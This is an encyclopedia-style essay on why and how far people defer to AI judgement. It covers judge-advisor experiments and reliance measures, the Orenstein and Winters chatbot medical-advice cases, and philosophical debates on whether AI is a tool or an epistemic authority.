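# Human deference to AI judgement and the social cognition behind it

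## What deferring to a machine means and how it is measured

A person defers to an AI system when they adopt its judgement on a question because it is the system's judgement, without having settled the question by their own reasoning. People also defer to doctors, reference books and one another, and psychologists and philosophers studied such deference long before it involved computers. Language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language, have widened the range of questions on which people defer to machines. People now ask chatbots, which run on these models, questions they would once have asked a person. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users a day ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health care, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026).

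One of those questions came from Orenstein, who describes in *chatgpt sent me to the er* how he woke with pain down the left side of his head, in the neck and jaw and behind the eye. He grinds his teeth at night and blamed that for the pain. He asked ChatGPT, which gave the same likely cause, and he took some ibuprofen. Then his neck began to hurt more than his jaw. An hour before eighteen guests were due for dinner, ChatGPT advised him to drop everything and go to the emergency room. His instinct was still to stay at home, but he went, and the advice turned out to be right.

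### Deference and its neighbours

Whether Orenstein deferred depends on why he went. If the reply pointed out which features of his pain did not fit a jaw problem, and he considered them and agreed, he was persuaded, because the same reasons would have convinced him just as well in an unsigned leaflet. If he did not understand the medical details and went because ChatGPT's answer was to go, he deferred. A rough test is whether the person would still hold the new view without knowing its source. Most real cases are mixed, since a layman who follows an argument about symptoms still has to take somebody's word that those symptoms are dangerous.

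*Epistemic deference*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines deference a little more broadly. It includes any change someone makes to their beliefs because of what others appear to believe, even if they ignore the others' reasons or find them unpersuasive. Under this definition, a person can defer partially, by moving towards a view without fully adopting it. The experiments below measure this partial movement.

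Reliance is a still broader term that means accepting or acting on a system's output for any reason, so Orenstein relied on ChatGPT under either explanation. A driver who follows the satnav's route because an employer requires it relies on the satnav without deferring to it, and may think the route is wrong.

Delegation is handing over a task. If Orenstein had asked ChatGPT to write to his guests and cancel the dinner, he would have delegated the writing without relying on ChatGPT for any of his beliefs. Offloading is using an outside aid for a mental operation one has already chosen, as when a diner splits a bill with a calculator. The diner accepts the figure unchecked, much as someone who defers would, so the border between offloading and deference is not sharp. But the diner has decided what to compute and knows what would make the answer correct, whereas Orenstein handed over the judgement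 of how serious his pain was.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study advice with a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", gives a first answer, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. Researchers built the design for human advisors, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) places it among the forerunners of current research on reliance on AI.

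When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a visitor to a fair guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets. The advice is 160, and the visitor's final guess is 130. The guess has moved half the distance to the advice, 30 out of 60, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives a weight of 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) rearrange the formula to show that the final estimate is a weighted average of the two opinions, w × advice + (1 − w) × first, where w is the weight. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it stops making sense as an average when the judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it. Such moves are rare.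 In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), over 95 per cent of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

On yes-or-no questions, a user can't move partway towards the AI's answer, so the equivalent measure is the switch rate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines this as the fraction of cases in which the user adopts the AI's answer, out of those in which the two initially disagreed. Researchers learn very little from cases of initial agreement. In a pilot with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, so the researchers left confirming advice out of the main experiment.

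Counting every case in which a person's final answer matches the machine's can greatly overstate deference, because the person may have agreed from the start. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked crowd workers in Japan to make 50 predictions each. Some participants judged from a short profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. The advisor was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases, and its advice came with a plain-language explanation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants with a single AI advisor ended up agreeing with it 80 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but in most of those cases they had already held the same view. When they initially disagreed, they switched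 in only 33 to 54 per cent of cases.

Both measures capture reliance, but whether they also capture deference depends on what the advisor supplies. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants read an explanation with each prediction, and some of those who switched may have found it convincing. Yaniv's participants saw only a number from a stranger identified by a letter, without any reasons. Even so, in one of his experiments people gave more weight to numbers that pointed towards the truth than to numbers that pointed away from it. Presumably the number prompted them to search their own memories, so part of the change in their estimates came from their own thinking.

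The design also requires participants to answer before they see the advice. Chatbot users often ask first and have no prior estimate, so their weight on advice is undefined even though they may be deferring completely.

### Why a high or low number proves nothing by itself

In the jar example, the visitor's weight of 0.5 was too low if the jar holds 160 sweets, and any weight above zero was a mistake if it holds 100. The weight alone doesn't show whether the visitor deferred by the right amount, and the switch rate has the same defect. Two people who each disagree with an AI on twenty yes-or-no questions, and switch to its answer on ten of them, both have a switch rate of 0.5. If the AI is right on ten of the twenty, one person could switch on exactly those ten and get all twenty right, while the other could switch on the ten where the AI is wrong and get none right.

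It matters which advice people take. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and the person either keeps their answer or switches to the AI's, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right, person's first answer wrong** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| **AI wrong, person's first answer right** | Overreliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

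Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* measures overreliance as a share of the cases where the AI is wrong and underreliance as a share of the cases where it is right, so a person can score badly on both. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants scored badly on both. On the income task, those with one AI advisor switched to its answer in 59 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and in 51 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 36 and 27 per cent for reoffending, and 42 and 44 per cent for dating. The groups were small, 26 to 30 people, and individuals varied widely, so a gap of a few points means little. Overall, though, participants seem to have adjusted how much they relied on the AI from task to task but could hardly tell its good advice from its bad.

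*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well but still fail this standard, because they are merely complying.

That seems too strict as a test of whether deferring is wise. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were right 64 per cent of the time before they saw any advice, and the AI was right 70 per cent of the time. A participant who copied every AI answer would have had an overreliance rate of 100 per cent and a score of 70 per cent. Those who judged the income cases themselves, with one AI to consult, averaged 70.6 per cent. For someone who cannot spot the errors of a better-informed source, always following it may be the best policy available,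 even if it looks foolish each time the source is wrong.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares AI advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. Overreliance means following advice that is worse than that answer, and underreliance means not following advice that is better. These definitions also work for questions with no single right answer, such as how to word a difficult letter, but applying them requires finding out what the person would have done alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that other researchers don't sort cases this way and test only whether the person and machine together do better than the person alone.

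Single stories are a poor guide for the same reason. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to the lawsuit, as reported by ARY News, ChatGPT recommended that he limit his movement and stay at home when he had recurrent dizzy spells, and told him that tenderness in his groin was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage by blood clots in the lungs, which doctors thought his lack of movement had probably brought on. These are allegations, and OpenAI responded that treating chatbots as the whole story oversimplifies people's medical decisions. If they are true, Winters, like Orenstein, trusted a chatbot on a medical question he couldn't settle for himself. Winters nearly died and Orenstein may owe the chatbot his life, but neither outcome shows how often such advice is right. The stories that circulate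 also tend to be the ones with dramatic endings. Michigan Public (2026) reports that stories of lifesaving advice from ChatGPT are surfacing online more and more often.

### What people do with one another's advice

Before AI, studies usually found that people gave advice too little weight. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them another student's estimate for each and let them revise. He paid a bonus for accuracy. The average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Himmelstein and Budescu report that the weight commonly ranges from 0.2 to 0.3 across studies, citing Soll and Larrick (1999, 2009) among others.

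An average weight of 0.27 can come from a group in which most people largely keep their own answers and a few adopt the advice entirely. In Yaniv's data, 58 per cent of individual answers had weights of 0.3 or less, 22 per cent had weights of 0.7 or more, and only a fifth fell in between. In a 2009 paper, Soll and Larrick drew attention to this split between people who average two opinions and people who choose one.

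A weight of 0.27 is called too low because the best weight is 0.5 when judge and advisor are equally accurate, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Their errors then partly cancel, and a weight of 0.5 cuts the typical error by 29 per cent. A weight of 0.27 still cuts it by 22 per cent. Yaniv's results fit this pattern. The best weight for his students, calculated using the true dates, averaged 0.44. The advice they did take reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and he calculated that giving it the best weight would have reduced the error by only a few per cent more.

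When the advisor is much better than the judge, so that the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight on the same assumptions is 0.8. That weight removes more than half of the judge's error, while a weight of 0.27 removes about a quarter. The habit of giving advice too little weight therefore loses little accuracy when the advisor and judge are equally good, but much more when the advisor is better. People who treated a very accurate AI the same way would rely on it far too little. Much of the current concern is about the opposite problem, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, the adoption of AI output with minimal scrutiny.

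Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. This fits his finding that the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less-informed half 0.33, since people who know more can think of more reasons for their first answer. A later experiment, *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, casts doubt on this explanation. Participants averaged when combining other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when revising their own. Neither unequal access to reasons nor an inflated view of oneself adequately explained their behaviour, so the cause of the discounting is much less well established than the discounting itself.

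Advice can also affect people without changing their answer. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that research focused on single best guesses defines heeding advice too narrowly, because people also have beliefs about how likely other answers are. Someone who keeps the same estimate may become much more confident in it. Tsuchiya and Baba found that confidence rose after AI advice in most of their conditions, a change that neither the weight on advice nor the switch rate measures.

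### Two kinds of influence, and three views of the machine

People also follow others for different reasons. In informational influence, they do so because the others are probably right, and in normative influence, they do so to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Yaniv's set-up left little room for normative influence, since his students typed their answers in private and earned money for accuracy. With a chatbot, the two can be hard to separate because both can lead to the same decision. Winters's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT often used the language of Christian ministry, with lines such as "Even this is under God's watch." If that language made a pastor more willing to comply, it may have done so by making the advice seem sounder or by making refusal feel like letting down a fellow believer.

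The lawsuit also depends on what sort of thing he was consulting. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports Winters' argument that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care. Philosophers and researchers take three main positions on the more general question of what sort of thing people are consulting when they consult an AI.

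People who treat an AI as a tool use it like a thermometer. They interpret and check its readings, and the AI is not responsible for the truth of those readings in the way a person giving testimony is. People who treat it as an authority believe it is much better placed than they are to get the truth in some domain. They give its judgement great weight or even let it replace their own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. People who treat it as a peer consider it about as well informed and reliable as they are on the question at hand, so a disagreement counts equally against both sides.

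The views part on these questions:

- Do people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person, and can machines exert the pressure of a group or a superior?
- Do users notice when the machine is wrong? The tool view leaves the checking to them.
- What does regular deferring do to a person's own judgement, including the judgement needed to decide when to defer?
- What happens to collective judgement when very many people consult the same few systems?
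- Are moral and political questions ones on which anybody, human or machine, can be an authority for someone else?

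## The view that AI should be treated as a tool

A parent who thinks a child has a fever can use a thermometer or ask a doctor. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker to explain the difference. A thermometer is a mere source. It supplies data, and the parent may wonder whether it is accurate but not whether it is sincere. A doctor is an informant, whom the parent can question and challenge, and whose change of mind matters. On the tool view, people should treat an AI system like the thermometer, even when it answers as fluently as a doctor.

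The argument for the view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testimony and expert advice require a speaker who understands what is said and answers for its truth.
2. AI systems neither understand what they produce nor answer for it.
3. A source of information that is not such a speaker is an instrument.
4. So people should use AI output as they use an instrument's reading, and the judgement stays with the user.

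Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because an AI system might be neither a speaker nor an instrument.

### What a speaker adds to the words

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2025) argues that the source of a text matters a great deal, even when two sources produce exactly the same words, because readers mainly want to engage with the mind behind the words. Someone who asserts something also conveys that they believe it for good reason and will take questions about it. They stake some of their reputation on it, and listeners keep track of who has been right about what.

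Listeners can also trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David thinks that Alice should be ostracised because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one witness rather than two, and he can find this out by asking them. The post describes a sentence written by a language model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". A model's text often can't be traced to a source, because it blends what many people have written into something that looks like a consensus.

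The post is mainly about people who publish such text as though somebody had written it. A commenter adds that this would be just as bad if language models turned out to have minds, because the text still wouldn't be the publisher's own testimony. Proponents of the tool view extend similar reasoning to people who know they are consulting a machine.

One reader of the post objected that the writer's state of mind matters very little for many texts. This reader would probably want to read a proof by a future model if it were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sceptics can accept that too. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message to a mailing list, Boom (2026) warns that language models are very good at producing plausible output with subtle flaws, but would trust a machine-written proof once a proof checker such as Lean had vetted it.

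Another reader compared two imaginary posts, one containing a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture and the other containing Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. (The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The number would keep its value if a machine had found it, but the accounts would be worthless if a machine had made them up. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, draws a similar distinction between computer code, which people value for what it does, and legal interpretation, which needs real reasoning behind it. According to the article, experiments with language models have shown that a machine can produce persuasive legal prose without legal reasoning.

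TsviBT replied that the proof example leaves out important cases, such as claims that are hard to verify and on which somebody stakes a reputation. Medical advice is often like this. Orenstein could not have checked ChatGPT's advice before deciding whether to go to the emergency room. But the reader who brought up the proof had also mentioned advice from a model that had already outperformed human experts on the same kind of question. Nobody can check an individual piece of that advice beforehand either, but the model's record is a good reason to believe it.

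The premise seems right about what testimony is, but people can have good reason to believe something without anyone's testimony. Holders of the tool view can accept this, since they trust thermometer readings. This means they can't argue that people should believe an AI's output less because it isn't testimony.

### Whether machines lack understanding and answerability

The claim that AI systems don't understand what they produce is the half of premise 2 that is easier to dispute. According to Scientific American, a language model cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world. As a counterexample, a commenter on TsviBT's post said that GPT-5-thinking, an OpenAI model, wrote code and corrected itself while working on a hard scientific task, and that models can also look up what they need on an unfamiliar topic. TsviBT answered other commenters that models may well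 have the mental states that grammar or simple facts require, but that they lack the deeper processes that generate new concepts. That answer replaces a flat denial with a claim about degree, which each new generation of models could overturn. In the post itself, TsviBT claims only that the mental elements are missing "as of 2025".

In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart argues that AI can help people gain what he calls pragmatic understanding, as a tool or even as a collaborator, but cannot have it. AI's lack of understanding may not matter to someone who only wants the right answer. Diners can split a bill with a calculator even though it doesn't understand division. Understanding matters more in unusual cases, because someone who knows why a rule works is more likely to notice when it doesn't apply.

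Answerability gives the tool view stronger support, though philosophers dispute that too. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) examines the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, which holds that chatbots can make assertions and already make some. Many would reply that talking to a chatbot is not a real conversation. *The Inconsistency Critique* sets aside the question of what AI output is and looks at how people treat it. People challenge a chatbot's claims and accept its corrections, as they would with an informant, and the article argues that treating it this way carries commitments.

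Responding to an AI as if it were a person does not commit people to thinking it is accountable like one, so it does not refute the tool view. Drivers argue with their satnavs without concluding that a satnav owes them an explanation. A doctor who gives careless advice can lose patients or a licence, but a chatbot loses nothing, so anyone who wants redress has to go to the company behind it, as Winters did when he sued OpenAI.

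*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents should be competent, falsifiable and virtuous in how they handle knowledge, with technical systems for tracing and verifying claims. Such agents would be easier to check and probably more accurate, but they could behave like honest speakers and still have nothing to lose by being wrong.

Another defence of machine testimony is that a model passes on other people's testimony, as an encyclopaedia does, because it learned from text that people wrote and, in many cases, stood behind. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) denies that this is enough. A model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of someone who testifies, and the human origin of its training text supports its output only if the corrections people made to one another survive training. The article predicts that training will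 preserve the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said a thing or what would count against it. For example, a model might retain the advice to rest when dizzy but lose the exceptions that a careful doctor attached to it. When a chatbot searches the web and links to its sources, users can recover some of this lost information by following the links.

### Experts and instruments

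Laypeople routinely accept the judgement of experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and Ross (2022) suggests comparing opaque AI systems with such experts. If people don't demand a full explanation from a radiologist, perhaps they shouldn't demand one from a program that reads scans.

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects this kind of analogy. Experts and AI systems are both opaque to some degree, but Boisseau disputes that this makes them both black boxes that deserve the same blind trust. One obvious difference is that other radiologists can usually follow a radiologist's reasoning even when the patient can't, but there may be nobody who understands everything a neural network (the kind of program behind current AI) learned in training. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has raised this problem about the use of AI in science.

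Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems are not experts, however accurate they are. They are responding to scholars who hold that a sufficiently accurate system deserves the standing of an expert, and that people are then obliged to rely on its predictions. Their argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. On this account, an expert must stand in the right relation to understanding and exercise intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) adds that expertise is also social, because people become experts by accomplishing something and having others recognise it. A system that solves problems much as people do is therefore still not an expert.

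Ferrario and colleagues still see a place for AI in expertise. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking can be spread across people and their equipment. They argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows what a scan-reading program tends to miss might be an example. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot alone at home probably isn't, because having access to the program doesn't teach them how to use it.

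Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau that people who draw the analogy want to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. This is a good reply as far as it goes, because a source could be much better placed than a layman to find the truth without having the abilities that Ferrario and colleagues require. Even they allow that AI can hold weak authority in certain contexts, according to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine (IBME) in Zurich.

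Majszak and Sartori also argue that AI is a new case because it can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022) thinks it fits neither category. People justify their belief that an instrument is reliable differently from their belief that an expert is, and in his view neither kind of justification covers deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. If either view is right, premise 3 fails, and proving that AI is not a speaker is not enough to prove that it is an instrument like a thermometer.

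DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that language models can count as credible experts in limited circumstances but not as credible ordinary testifiers, such as people who tell others that a road is closed. DuVall draws on one prominent account of ordinary testimony, from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, in which a trustworthy speaker has to be both sincere and competent. A series of tests can establish a model's competence in a subject, but it is hard to say what would establish its sincerity.

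### Machines presented as persons

A social version of the tool view holds that the people who build and sell AI should not present it as a person, whatever it can do. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued for this in 2010. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did so in 2023, when he warned of "counterfeit people", and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, did so in 2025.

Machines that pass for people raise a worry similar to the one about counterfeit money. Shopkeepers accept most banknotes without testing them because a central bank stands behind the real ones. People likewise take one another's word for many things because a speaker who turns out to be wrong has to answer for it. They extend this trust to a machine they mistake for a person, although nobody answers for its words in the same way. Fluent writing makes the problem worse because readers tend to trust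 it.

The verbs used to describe AI matter too. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau complains that people "unscrupulously" present AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. A thermometer shows a number, and a parent or doctor decides whether it means a fever. By the same reasoning, a program that sorts scans classifies them, and there is no diagnosis until a qualified person makes one.

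OpenAI's position in the Winters case shows how hard it is to apply this rule to a chatbot. The company says, as the tool view recommends, that ChatGPT is not a doctor, but this statement may have little effect on a pastor if the chatbot talks to him like a fellow believer, as the lawsuit alleges. Experiments can test how much such humanlike features change people's willingness to defer.

Removing everything humanlike would be a mistake, though. Conversation lets users ask why, object, and request another explanation, which can help them find errors. They can't do any of this with a number on a dial, and a machine can support it without claiming to have feelings or a life story.

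### How much to believe a thermometer

The hardest objection to the tool view, which remains even if the others fail, is that calling something a tool doesn't tell anyone how much to believe it. A parent who feels a child's forehead and guesses 37.5 °C will believe a thermometer that shows 39.1 °C. In the terms of the judge-advisor experiments, the parent gives the reading a weight of 1, and few doctors ever receive such complete deference. Someone who follows the advice to treat ChatGPT as a tool may therefore believe everything it produces, or may believe none of it, because a broken thermometer is also a tool.

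People who hold the view can answer that thermometers have earned this deference. Anyone can check a thermometer's accuracy by putting it in melting ice and in boiling water, where the right readings are known. A user can test an AI system in the same way, on questions with known answers, without understanding how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) describes an exchange in which Baron says that it can and Fan says that opacity rules it out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

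A source's good record justifies trusting it only on the kinds of cases in that record. Suppose a clinic tries a chatbot on 200 past cases and it gets 180 right. If 190 of the cases were common complaints and 10 were rare diseases, the chatbot could have got 175 of the common ones right and only 5 of the rare ones. A patient with a rare disease would then be relying on a source that was right in only half of such cases, despite its overall score of 90 per cent.

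A glass thermometer that is right at 0 °C and at 100 °C will be nearly right at 39 °C, because the liquid expands steadily as it warms. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, calls AI systems learned measurement instruments, because they learn from data how to get from an input to a result, while older instruments rely on a fixed physical relation. She argues that this challenges the usual assumptions about measurement and uncertainty. Someone testing an AI system has no equivalent of steady expansion from which to infer how it will perform between the tested cases, and has to start again when the company changes the model.

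Most users can't run such tests. Orenstein had no set of headache cases with known causes on which to test ChatGPT, and couldn't have put one together before his guests arrived. He would have had to trust somebody else's results, just as most people trust the manufacturer when they buy a thermometer. The tool view therefore often leaves the user to judge only whether the system is good enough at questions about pain, not whether the pain is dangerous. Even that limited judgement may depend on deferring to the people who tested the system.

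The tool view offers more guidance on where to use a machine. A thermometer measures one quantity over a marked range. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also has a narrow use, and laboratories can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses it as an example of an opaque system that scientists can rely on without the rich kind of trust they place in colleagues.

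Chatbots have no such marked range and answer questions about headaches, history and God in the same confident prose. People asked about a specialised subject will generally admit when they don't know, but TsviBT found language models much less likely to do so, at least in reproductive biology. *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* argues for a related reason that comparing language models with pocket calculators is a category mistake, because what people think they are trusting is only a thin layer over what they actually trust. Someone using a calculator at least knows what the machine is for.

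A cautious user could treat a chatbot's answer as a pointer to other sources. Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can generative AI produce novel evidence*, argue that generative AI can at least supply higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. If ChatGPT links a set of symptoms to a dangerous condition, doctors have probably written about the link somewhere, and the user can look for their work. People who hold the tool view can recommend this kind of search for many questions, though not when the user has to act within the hour. Khosrowi and Finn also explore a bolder claim, that AI could produce new evidence on a par with expert judgement. A user who accepted that claim would have much less reason to look further.

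Responsibility also separates a tool from an adviser. Koskinen holds that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for AI systems whose workings nobody knows. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science depends on trust between people but argues that scientists can still take responsibility for opaque systems. His position seems more workable. A doctor can take responsibility for prescribing a drug without knowing exactly how it works, if the trials were good and the doctor watches for side effects.

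The law may come to rely on a similar idea. Lawfare notes that if courts protected human expression but not machine output, a text's status might depend on whether a person had written, selected, edited or adopted it (knowingly put it forward as their own). Readers can rarely tell from the text which of these happened, so if they want somebody to answer for a claim, that person would need to take responsibility for it openly.

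Treating AI as a tool does not put all the responsibility on the user. A parent who misreads a thermometer has made a mistake, but if the thermometer itself reads two degrees too low, the manufacturer may have to pay for the harm. An AI company therefore cannot show that a customer is to blame for believing its chatbot just by calling the chatbot a tool.

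## The view that AI can be an authority

People who see AI as an authority start by asking how much to believe a source, a question the tool view leaves open. An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than oneself to get the truth in some domain. A source can therefore be an authority for one person and not for another. Jäger's handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022) borrows the example of a grandmother who is an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, although she is no expert on fish. The gap has to be large, so if one person is right 80 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, Jäger would not normally treat the first as an authority for the second.

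Since authority in this sense doesn't require expertise, someone can agree with *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems are not experts and still ask whether they are authorities. On the account Jäger prefers, the follower must correctly believe that the source is much better placed, so a quack is not an authority for the patients who admire him. Authority can also lapse. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority.

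### Letting a verdict replace one's own reasons

The current debate began with the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who built on the work of Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics. Raz held that people should let a legitimate authority's directive replace their own reasons for and against an action, rather than add it to them. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. According to her preemption thesis, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing the same thing.

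Suppose a patient thinks a mole is harmless because it is small and has been there for years, but a dermatologist thinks it is dangerous. A patient who preempts now believes the mole is dangerous only because the dermatologist does. Zagzebski distinguishes replacing a reason from ignoring it, so the patient may remember that the mole is small but no longer counts this as evidence that it is harmless. Baril explains in a review of *Epistemic Authority* that the patient's reason doesn't depend on what the dermatologist concludes. If the dermatologist had thought the mole harmless, the patient would have had the same kind of reason to believe that.

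Zagzebski says I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach a true belief by believing what they believe than by working the matter out myself. I should also do so if I judge that the belief I take from them is more likely to survive my later reflection than one I work out myself. This second test matters most when nobody can look up the right answer, as with moral questions, where the idea of authority is especially contentious.

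Neither test requires the authority to be a person. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski accepts that a GPS system can be an authority, though she thinks a person who tells us something has a stronger kind of authority, because it involves trust between speaker and listener. Baril reports that Zagzebski takes the same view of thermometers. The parent who believes the thermometer over a hand on the child's forehead is therefore treating a tool as an authority. The two views of AI are compatible on this point, since a person can use a machine as an instrument and still let its reading settle the question.

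### Machines as authorities

Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that language models can be authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes the dilemma that led Hauswald to this conclusion. People relate to language models much as novices relate to human authorities, but on the standard view an authority knows or understands more than the novice, and models may lack the beliefs that knowledge requires. Hauswald changed the definition of authority rather than deny that models are authorities or grant that they have beliefs. On his definition, deferring to a model means taking its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they indicate.

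Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it, and authority would mean only reliability. I doubt the broad definition does much harm to someone deciding how much to believe, because people are right to rely on tree rings for a tree's age. It would do harm if people also expected a chatbot to do the other things they expect of a human authority, such as take responsibility for mistakes.

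Mizrahi would deny that models are authorities, because nobody can hold them accountable for their outputs. He also argues that they don't qualify if they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for its truth. That second argument has less force against a system with a measured record of accuracy, because researchers can count its errors whatever process produced them.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the machine version of Zagzebski's thesis AI preemptionism. It holds that when a user recognises an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output there should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Lange rejects this view but explains its appeal. In narrow domains, some AI systems are more accurate than human experts. They don't get tired, and they can improve much faster than a person can gain experience. Lange adds that they work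 without social or economic pressures, which seems doubtful for a commercial chatbot whose maker wants customers to come back. He also notes that language models can change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the order of the options changes.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz, whose example was advice about when to sell shares. Applied to an AI system, it goes like this:

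1. On questions of a certain kind, the AI is right more often than I am.
2. I want to be right on these questions as often as I can.
3. If I always adopt the AI's answer, I will be right as often as it is.
4. If I also let my own reasons count, I will sometimes reject its answer, and I will then be wrong more often than right.
5. So I should let the AI's answer replace my own reasons.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that somebody has to establish for each kind of question. Premise 3 is true by arithmetic. The dispute is mostly about premise 4, and a simple calculation shows how far it holds.

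Suppose an AI is right on 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong. Both are then right on 63 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.7) and both wrong on 3 per cent (0.1 × 0.3). Only the AI is right on 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.3), and only the person on 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7).

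| | Share of all cases | Chance that the AI's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.66, about 95% |
| They disagree | 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 | 0.27 / 0.34, about 79% |

The person should side with the AI either way. Someone who keeps their own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements will be right 85 per cent of the time, instead of the 90 per cent they would get by always copying the AI. Premise 4 describes this loss in accuracy.

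But people can count their own reasons without rejecting the AI's answer. In this example, a person who weighs the two opinions correctly will give the AI's more weight every time, and so will be right in 90 per cent of cases, just like the person who preempts. Raz wrote that only preemption would bring his performance up to the authority's level, but this is false for anyone who gives both opinions their proper weight.

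Preemptionists could reply that real people weigh advice badly. Yaniv's students gave advice too little weight, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. People like that might do better if they always followed the authority than if they weighed its judgement against their own. I find this the most persuasive case for preemption, but it only supports deference as a rule of thumb and doesn't show that a person's own reasons stop being evidence.

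### What one's own view still adds

In the example, the person's own opinion never changes the answer, but it should change how confident they are. Someone who preempts will always be 90 per cent confident. Someone who uses both opinions will be about 95 per cent confident when the opinions agree and 79 per cent when they don't. A patient who would accept an operation only if at least 85 per cent sure of the diagnosis should go ahead if the opinions agree and ask for another test if they don't.

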